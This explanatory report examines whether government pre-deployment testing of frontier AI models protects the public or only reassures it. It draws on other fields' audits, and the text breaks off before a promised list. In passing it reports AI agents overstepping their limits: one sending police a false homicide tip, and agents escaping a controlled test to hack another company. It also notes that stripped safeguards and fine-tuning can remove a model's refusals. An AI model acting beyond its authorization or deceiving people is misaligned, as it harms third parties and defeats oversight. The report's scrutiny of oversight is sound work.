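# Performative reassurance or substantive assessment: how to tell whether government testing of AI protects the public

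## Who tests AI models for governments, and how a test can reassure without protecting

Several governments now test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model to customers or the public. Officials and companies cite the tests as grounds for public confidence, and legislators, journalists and citizens have to decide how much to trust these claims.

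The public often has little information about government tests of AI models. In early September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the company had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for US government review, and he called the process "productive". The review was voluntary, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed in June. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had finished the framework for such reviews by the beginning of August but had not released it. Outsiders did not know what standards the government applied, and neither the administration nor the companies had to publish results or even say who had taken part. Altman's remark may have been accurate, but the public could not learn from it what the government had looked for or found.

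### The testing bodies

The civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and gave it its present name in autumn 2026, after an order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also describes the centre as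 industry's "primary point of contact" in government and includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation among its tasks. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISSI tests models but does not license them. National security agencies, chiefly the National Security Agency, are responsible for the classified cyber assessments under the executive order, so "US government review" can mean the work of quite different offices.

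CAISSI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests advanced models, some of them before release, and publishes part of what it finds. It is larger than CAISSI, with about eight times the budget according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Like CAISSI, it is not a regulator, so it can advise a developer but cannot forbid a release. Such institutes usually lack regulatory power. In a discussion published by Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, one speaker counted ten such institutes or similar offices around the world and named only the EU AI Office as a regulatory body. South Korea's institute was to evaluate models under a new national law, with enforcement left to others.

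The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. This oversight is mandatory. The Office can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. However, much of the oversight relies on documents that developers write, so a model can comply with the Act without European officials having tested it.

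The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an audit body that works for Congress and examines how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes. A GAO audit of CAISSI could establish whether the centre had the staff for its task and followed its own procedures, but not whether Astra is dangerous. Private auditors, by contrast, audit the AI companies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to information that the companies do not publish.

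### Four kinds of test

"Testing" covers at least four activities, and a claim that a model "passed" usually rests on one or two of them.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Edwards notes that developers often supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This suits the purpose, because testers can't measure an ability if the model refuses to use it. But a reassuring score covers only the abilities tested. AP mentions a recent case in which an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps with little human prompting, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Sending a false tip takes no rare skill, so a finding that a model is poor at chemistry or hacking would have given no warning of it.

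Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account suspensions that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a test of safeguards measures how well they work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, working with CAISSI, wrote 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses and put them to about 30 advanced models. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it answered in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them. The questions are ambiguous by design, so an answer is not always a failure, but recognising a hazard plainly did not lead the models to hold back. A model that refuses every dangerous request, meanwhile, still has the underlying ability, and a thief who copies the model and strips out the refusals can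 use it. Some safeguards also lie outside the model. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. A test of the model alone would not show whether a developer has this kind of protection.

A test of behaviour examines what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it, particularly whether it stays within the limits of its task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how agents are evaluated, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way. Testers would see that mistake only by reading through all the agent's steps. Good behaviour in this sense is little evidence of effective safeguards, because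 an agent that does exactly what its user wants, and nothing more, is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else.

The last kind reviews the company's practices: how it guards its models against theft, how it uses them internally, and who decides on a release and on what evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging the risk of a whole organisation by evaluating one component, and note that a model can cause harm even if the public never uses it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing, as The Straits Times reports in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. An evaluation of the product that customers receive would not have examined how OpenAI ran its own experiments. But a company that runs its experiments well can still build a harmful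 model.

### Two questions that separate assessment from reassurance

Testing is a substantive assessment if it could have found the danger in question and its findings could change what happens. Performative reassurance is public confidence based on an oversight process that would have looked the same whether or not the system was dangerous.

For car safety tests, the answer to both questions is yes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and measures the effect on the body. According to AP, the agency's researchers then analyse the data, share it with the public and prescribe national standards. A weak car gives worse readings than a strong one, and the readings inform both buyers and safety standards.

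Either condition can fail without the other. If a regulator has full power to forbid a release but reads only the developer's own summary of its tests, a bad result would matter a great deal but has almost no way of occurring. If a skilled laboratory gets a model to show a dangerous ability but reports it after the release, to an office with no duty to act, the test could have come out differently but no decision depended on it. Each assessment also needs to specify the danger it tests for, because a chemistry test can answer the first question for chemical weapons and still be useless for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

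On the second question, a test can have consequences without a legal veto, though critics sometimes treat one as necessary. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), written while the White House was still considering its plan for reviews, argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and noted that the review would not necessarily block a release. The principle is sound, but a developer that learns of a flaw before release may repair it, and the stated goal of the executive order was to make the models more secure. To show that a test is meaningful oversight, a government needs evidence that somebody would have acted on a bad result. Under a voluntary scheme, that is mostly the developer, which has money at stake in the release.

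The answers can also depend on who is asking. Officials who read the results of the Astra review may have had a substantive assessment. The public was told only that the review had taken place and was productive. OpenAI could have said the same after a worrying result, because no rule required it to disclose one, so any reassurance the public took from the statement alone was performative, however good the review may have been.

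A test can reassure without protecting even when the testers are honest and able, because their method may miss the danger or they may run out of time. Hatheway grants that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but denies that they are independent of industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the classified cyber assessments and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors. Even a conscientious director makes errors. A correct finding also goes out of date, within days or weeks by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

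An empty test can be worse than no test, because people relax other precautions when they rely on it. A hospital or a power company that believes the government has checked a model may skip its own trial. An insurer may ask fewer questions, and a legislature may put off a law. Brundage and colleagues recommend audits partly because justified trust allows organisations to deploy AI with confidence in high-stakes settings. Unjustified trust can also lead organisations to deploy AI in those settings. An empty test does this harm only where somebody trusts the result and would otherwise have been more careful.

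### Public opinion on who should test

Polls partly show how ready the public is to believe such claims, though those cited here are all American. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company; respondents could evidently give more than one answer. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked which three entities people most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry again came first, with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. Distrust of the companies' leaders is wider still. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely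 Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll of September 24 to 27, 2026, said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

Government testing is popular when pollsters ask about it alone, but the level of support varies with the wording. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, for its *AI Toplines* (2026). After giving them an argument on each side, it asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" Overall, 59% supported it, as did 65% of Republicans. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also an advocacy group, surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8 to 10 and found that 77% supported federal testing of AI systems before their public release. Its question presented the testing as a plan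 President Trump was considering and included no counterargument. A politician's name can account for a gap of that size. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republican support for an unrelated AI proposal was 59% without Senator Bernie Sanders's name in the question and 48% with it.

People can support testing in general without trusting a particular verdict. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 30% named the government, 14% named Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. The same respondents were far surer about the conditions they wanted, with 89% favouring compulsory publication of safety-test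 results, 89% independent review before deployment, and 80% a federal power to block a risky system. AIPI's respondents likewise preferred required to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%.

Trust in the testers may also have little to do with the tests. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) measured trust in federal agencies in general. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Trust that shifts in this way doesn't show whether a test could have found anything.

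Readers can most easily judge a claim that a government has tested a model by asking questions in a fixed order. The first questions are which model the testers examined, for which danger, and what exactly anyone has claimed. The next are what access, time and expertise the testers had, and whether their test could have detected the danger. If the results are confidential or classified, readers can ask what outsiders can still verify. The last questions are who controls the testers and what a bad finding could have changed.

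## How oversight becomes symbolic: the record in other fields

Oversight that reassures without protecting is much older than AI, and scholars of employment law and of auditing have described how it comes about.

### How courts came to accept the form

The civil rights laws of the 1960s forbade discrimination at work but were vague about what employers had to do to comply, and enforcement was weak. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, the American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman described how employers used that latitude. They set up equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures that outsiders could see, while managers kept most of their control over hiring and promotion. Once enough employers had these structures, an employer without them looked suspect. Compliance is symbolic when an organisation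 adopts the visible forms of a rule, such as offices, reports and tests, without achieving the rule's purpose. Edelman did not claim that every equal-opportunity office was ineffective, but outsiders could not tell whether one was effective just from the fact that it existed.

For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues read federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and graded how much weight judges gave these structures. Some judges only mentioned them, some treated them as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and some deferred to them, inferring fair treatment from the presence of a policy or procedure without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

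Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the regulated organisations help determine what the law means. Employers invent a form of compliance, their lawyers and personnel managers recommend it to one another, and judges who see it everywhere come to treat it as what the law requires. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made part of this explicit when it allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by pointing to a complaints procedure that the employee had unreasonably failed to use. The dangerous abilities of an AI model are even harder for a minister or a judge to observe than discrimination in a large company, so one would expect them to defer at least as much on AI.

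### Audits of the controls

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can't watch every operation or recheck every decision, so they examine the organisation's own system of control. In a hospital, they might check whether there is a procedure for errors and whether somebody signed the form. Power called this "the control of control". Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check, and a hospital with good records can get a clean report without anyone examining how its patients fared.

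Michael Power expected auditing to have one of two results. In what he called decoupling, a special unit supplies the auditors with documents while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit distorts the daily work, because staff focus on whatever leaves a record. When a scandal exposes a failed audit, people usually demand more auditing, since few had stated what a successful audit would have found.

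Checking controls is often sensible. An auditor who confirms that two people must approve every payment learns something about thousands of payments. But the method fails when nobody samples the payments themselves. If a clean report then gives the system credibility it has not earned, the result is audit washing. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing of AI developers, warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise".

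### A model of proxy compliance

Symbolic compliance can also follow from ordinary incentives, without any change in what people believe. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows this with an economic model of an AI vendor and a deployer that buys its system, such as a hospital. The model represents the regulator only as fixed levels of penalties and independent audit capacity.

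The vendor moves first. It chooses how open the system will be to inspection (auditability, t) and how much it will do to reduce harm (mitigation, e). If the risk at the outset is θ, the probability of harm after mitigation is θ − e. The deployer buys the system if t reaches a minimum set by procurement rules, and then decides how closely to monitor it (m). If harm follows, the regulator can impose the evidence-based penalty only where somebody has produced usable evidence. The probability of such evidence is the detection function:

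p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

Here α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring contribute to p, which is zero without either. Each additional unit of auditability or monitoring adds less than the one before. Independent audits add a further amount, Δ, which the vendor cannot reduce.

The vendor stops at the minimum t, because more openness costs money and exposes it to more penalties. It then chooses mitigation according to

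e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ), up to a maximum of θ

where λF is the scale of the penalty, k is the cost of mitigation, and H is the pressure from evidence that the vendor's openness and the deployer's monitoring produce. Lock-in weakens that pressure. A hospital that has built its work around one system, and would pay heavily to replace it, can do little with evidence of a fault, so it monitors less. The vendor then has less reason to mitigate.

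Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as meeting the visible minimum while mitigating less than would be best for society as a whole. With no independent audits, a vendor tips into it at sufficiently high switching costs if

(λF / k) × (1 − exp(−α × the minimum t)) < the socially best e

The left side is the mitigation the vendor would choose if the deployer did no monitoring. In the worked example, the starting risk is 0.6, the minimum t is 0.2 and the other parameters are 1. The left side is then 0.18 and the socially best mitigation is 0.6, so the condition holds easily.

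| Setting in the example | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

With the switching cost set to zero in the same equations, mitigation still reaches only about 0.39, so lock-in worsens proxy compliance in this example but does not cause it. Independent audit capacity of about 0.42 would be enough for full mitigation at any level of lock-in. But the penalty multiplies the whole detection term, so if the penalty is zero, even a perfect audit adds nothing unless a reporting duty or liability for the harm itself gives the vendor another reason to act.

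The model rests on strong assumptions. Everyone knows the risk in advance, whereas testers of advanced AI are still trying to find out what the risk is. The deployer can see how much the vendor has mitigated the risk, but decides whether to buy based only on the procurement minimum. There is one vendor and one round of play, so a reputation for carelessness can't hurt the vendor later. Burnat and Davidson present their numbers as an illustration, and they accept that a captured or ceremonial audit would add little to Δ. The model makes it plausible that proxy compliance is a rational choice, but finding out whether and how often it happens requires looking at actual cases.

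### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate (0.4) divided by the men's (0.5), or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool with a very low one after publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

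The law also lets employers judge whether it applies to them. It applies only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule a human decision. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A few months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

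The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine was in theory $547,500 a year, while publishing an audit that showed a disparity could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

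The audits that did appear were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Some auditors had used invented data, including applicant scores from a random-number function, which cannot show how a tool treats real people. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that the tool in the example above had also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women it had rejected, the women's selection rate would fall from 40 in 100 to 40 in 150, and their impact ratio to about 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case, in which all the missing applicants belong to one group, to the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known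 ones, the share fell to 28%.

Companies still drew comfort from the results, in a clear case of audit washing. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

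The city's enforcement did not make up for these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city department covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants most needed an enforcer in those cases. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had flagged one problem and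 the Comptroller's team at least 17. Langley works for a vendor of bias audits, and a problem on an auditor's list is not a proven violation, but the department evidently missed most of the problems that another public body could find.

This was foreseeable from the rules in 2023. The employer decided whether it was covered, no public register collected the audits, and the department had to wait for complaints from applicants who often could not know that software had screened them. *Auditing Work*, for which Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, also traces the failure to the law itself, which did not clearly define the tools or an independent auditor and so left auditors, vendors and employers to settle its practical meaning among themselves. Edelman described a similar process, in which regulated firms fill in the meaning of the law.

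### Forensic software without a failing grade

Clear coverage does not help much if the audit standard is loose. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to judge how strongly a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, points to a suspect. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, describes what such a test should achieve, above all limits that show which kinds of sample the software can analyze reliably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five published test reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs.

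All five could count as meeting the standard's requirements on a generous reading, but they fell short of its aims. In real cases, analysts must estimate how many people contributed to a mixture and enter that number into the software. Two laboratories entered the true number instead, which made their tests easier than real casework. In a New York report that did use estimates, analysts had counted too few people in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly excluded real contributors in up to 16% of comparisons. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had never stated what it expected. None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out using the software on any type of sample.

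The word "compliant" needs qualifying, because only the Maryland report claims to meet the standard and three of the five reports are older than it. Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the most permissive reading of the standard, to see how little a laboratory could do and still comply. They had only five of the roughly one hundred reports they estimate exist, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. But the dates strengthen their argument in one respect, because if laboratories could satisfy the standard with work they did before it existed, it required little that was new.

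Courts nevertheless give weight to compliance. In *United States v. Anderson*, the judge treated the software's conformity with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence. In two other federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratories had set in their own tests. A stated limit can therefore protect a defendant, but the defence cannot make this argument if the laboratory never set one.

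The standard was weak because it required laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they could do without reaching any particular result. It did not require them to write down in advance what would count as failure, so a reader could not tell which result would have led a laboratory to restrict the software.

### Airport screening and the items nobody counted

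In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security sent investigators posing as ordinary passengers through airport checkpoints with mock explosives and weapons, without the screeners' knowledge. The government classified the detailed results, but ABC News reported that June that the screeners had missed the items in 67 of 70 attempts. The detection rate, the probability that a test raises an alarm when the danger is present, was therefore about 4%. Even with a generous allowance for chance in so few attempts, the rate is unlikely to have been much above 12%, though investigators who know the procedures are harder to catch than careless travellers.

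Travellers had seen only uniforms, scanners and queues. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, regularly announced how many guns its screeners had found in carry-on bags. That count rises when screeners become more alert, but also when more people carry guns, and it leaves out every gun that got through. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many dangerous items people brought to the checkpoints. Anyone could have asked for that number before 2015, and its absence was the warning sign. Covert tests supply it because the investigators bring the items themselves. The Government Accountability Office has since applied the method to AI chatbots.

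### Two stress tests of banks

A stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators ran one on the 19 largest American bank holding companies. That May they published each bank's results, including the losses they expected on each kind of loan. Ten banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. They had six months to raise it, and the Treasury would provide it if investors did not. Confidence in the banks recovered, and most of the money came from private sources.

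European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By November the Irish government was negotiating an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and in December it took control of Allied Irish. The following March, Ireland's central bank ordered four Irish banks, including the two that had passed, to raise €24 billion.

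The American and European tests differed less in the severity of their scenarios than in which losses they counted and what would happen if a bank failed. The American adverse scenario had unemployment averaging 8.9% in 2009, below the actual figure of 9.3%. The European test applied losses on government bonds only to those that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their bonds to maturity and investors feared a government default above all. The European supervisors also had no common fund to rescue a bank that failed. A long list of failures might have caused a panic that they could not stop, so they had a reason to prefer a short list. American officials could report bad results because the Treasury had money to support the banks.

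The comparison can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the money, and the Treasury's promise alone might have calmed investors in 2009. But readers could already see the European test's weakness in July 2010. The supervisors published their treatment of government bonds with the results, which showed that the test had left out most of the danger that worried the markets.

### When form gains substance

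Symbolic oversight can also develop into something useful. European bank supervision improved after 2010. In 2014, as the European Central Bank prepared to take over supervision of large banks, it examined 130 of them, this time reviewing their loan books, and found a capital shortfall of €25 billion across 25 banks. By then supervisors had more staff, better data and a clearer idea of what investors would believe. They also had practice from the earlier, weaker exercises and a public failure to learn from.

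Employment, where Edelman found so much symbolism, offers similar evidence. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity measures led to more women and Black people in management. Training on its own did little. Workplaces that made somebody responsible, through a committee or a dedicated member of staff, made broader gains, and training worked better there too. Even someone appointed for show may come to take the job seriously and gain allies.

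Even Local Law 144 had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, although the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because no law requires anyone to disclose bias among the human reviewers who replace the tools. After the Comptroller's review, the city department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI Consulting expects stronger enforcement as a result, but it carries out these audits itself and would benefit if employers expected it too.

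A testing programme does not become substantive just by getting older. After the 2015 tests, the Secretary of Homeland Security replaced the acting head of the screening agency and ordered new training. Two years later, ABC News reported that screeners had failed about 80% of the time in another round of covert tests. That was better than in 2015, if the two rounds were comparable, but still very poor. Anyone who defends a young testing programme by saying it will mature should be able to point to new staff, better methods or a past mistake that it no longer makes.

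Critics need evidence too. If they take a clean result as proof that the testers were blind to problems, and a bad result as proof that the testers staged it, nothing could refute their charge. Academic definitions can encourage such charges. In Burnat and Davidson's model, any vendor that falls even slightly short of the social ideal counts as proxy-compliant, which in practice would include nearly every company. Wright and colleagues were more careful when they declined to call 373 silent employers lawbreakers. Critics who make a serious charge of theatre name the danger that the process would miss and say what would prove them wrong. The airport investigators tested such a charge, which would have failed if the screeners had found 60 of the 70 items.

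## Establishing what was tested and what was claimed

The first check needs no technical knowledge. A reader can copy down the public claim word for word, with the speaker and the date, and try to list five facts beneath it: which version of the model the testers had, which risks they tested for, what threshold they applied, when they tested, and what the developer changed between the test and the release. Some of these facts will usually be missing. Until someone supplies a missing fact, the claim gives no grounds for confidence on that point, though the gap doesn't show that the testers neglected it.

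Two statements by Altman show why his exact words matter. In September 2026 he called the review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* adds his comment on joining a voluntary scheme: "But we of course did it." He was claiming that OpenAI took part and that the process went well, not reporting a finding about the model. He had said more in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing* quotes him telling CNBC that officials "would test and find things", and that OpenAI would either address the problem or argue that the behaviour was a good one. This is a stronger claim because it describes findings and responses, although Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*,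 notes that Altman did not say what the changes were.

"Took part", "completed", "passed" and "won approval" are four different claims, and people easily confuse them when repeating them. The reader also needs to know which process the speaker means. Developers' agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), are separate from the executive order, as is the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026 under the accord. Hiring that auditor would not show whether a company had taken part in a review under the order, or what the result was.

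### Filling in the record

A product name can cover several models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't do as well as the company wanted on "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A statement that the government reviewed "Astra" could refer to any of these models, and a good result for one is only indirect evidence about the next.

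The word "threshold" has several meanings. OpenAI's own "critical" level for cyber capability triggers stronger safeguards inside the company. The government's classified threshold determines which models it asks to examine. Neither threshold bars a developer from releasing a model that exceeds it. If a company announces that its model fell "below the threshold", readers need to know what would have happened above it.

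The date of a test shows which rules applied and how finished the model was. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26 and more widely in July, before the agencies had completed their framework, so Altman's account of that review may not apply to Astra. Developers may also submit a model while they are still training it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, praised the order's short window because companies could "synchronize" the government's work with their other preparations for release. This saves time, but the version tested may differ from the final one.

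Changes between test and release can support a claim that testing protects the public. If OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 because of what officials found, the review had an effect. But the released model then differed from the one officials first tested, and a fix can fail or cause a new fault. The record should therefore state whether anyone retested the model after the last change.

Changes after release are harder to follow. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, and it usually costs a small fraction of the original training. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-6 Astra for security research and released it to vetted customers as GPT-6 Cyber. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on OpenAI's own test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1% for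 GPT-5.6 Cyber, and helped the company's researchers write working exploits for 588 previously unknown Linux flaws. These are OpenAI's figures, and outsiders have verified few of them. A reader who knows only that the government reviewed Astra can't tell whether any official examined GPT-6 Cyber. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

New tools can make an old test result obsolete even if the model and its version number stay the same. A model that only writes text can describe an attack, but with a web browser, a way to run code and a set of passwords, it may be able to carry one out.

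Agents built from several models, or from many copies of one, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of attempts. A product that makes 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that reviews should cover the whole system: which models call which others, what tools and data they can reach, and how a failure in one spreads. If a bank combines models from three developers, each developer may have submitted its model for testing without anyone testing the combination.

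### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a way of selecting models and a framework for developers to share them.

The selection depends on a classified benchmarking process, a set of standard tests whose content is secret. The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and no other danger. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks.

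The framework is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and may work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The order bars reading these provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

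The order's 30-day period comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", but news reports often say it comes before public release. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government would vet "national security risks" for up to 30 days "before their public release", which makes the order sound broader and closer to the final product than it is. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* gives the correct reading and notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

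Early access for partners can itself be a large release. On the day of the signing, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, from roughly 50 organisations to 200. A developer may keep changing a model for weeks while partners use it, and the order does not provide for a second assessment before public release. The phrase "up to" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so three days of access would comply as well as thirty.

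Many observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, also describes a de facto licensing regime. An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without statutory authority. The order contains no standard for release, so when officials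 approve a release, as they did in July, a reader can't learn from the order what standard the model met.

### What "completed review" could mean

The order provides for a benchmark, a designation and a period of access, but does not define what completing them means. It does not use the words "review", "test" or "safety". A company that said its model had "completed review under Executive Order 14409" could mean any of the following.

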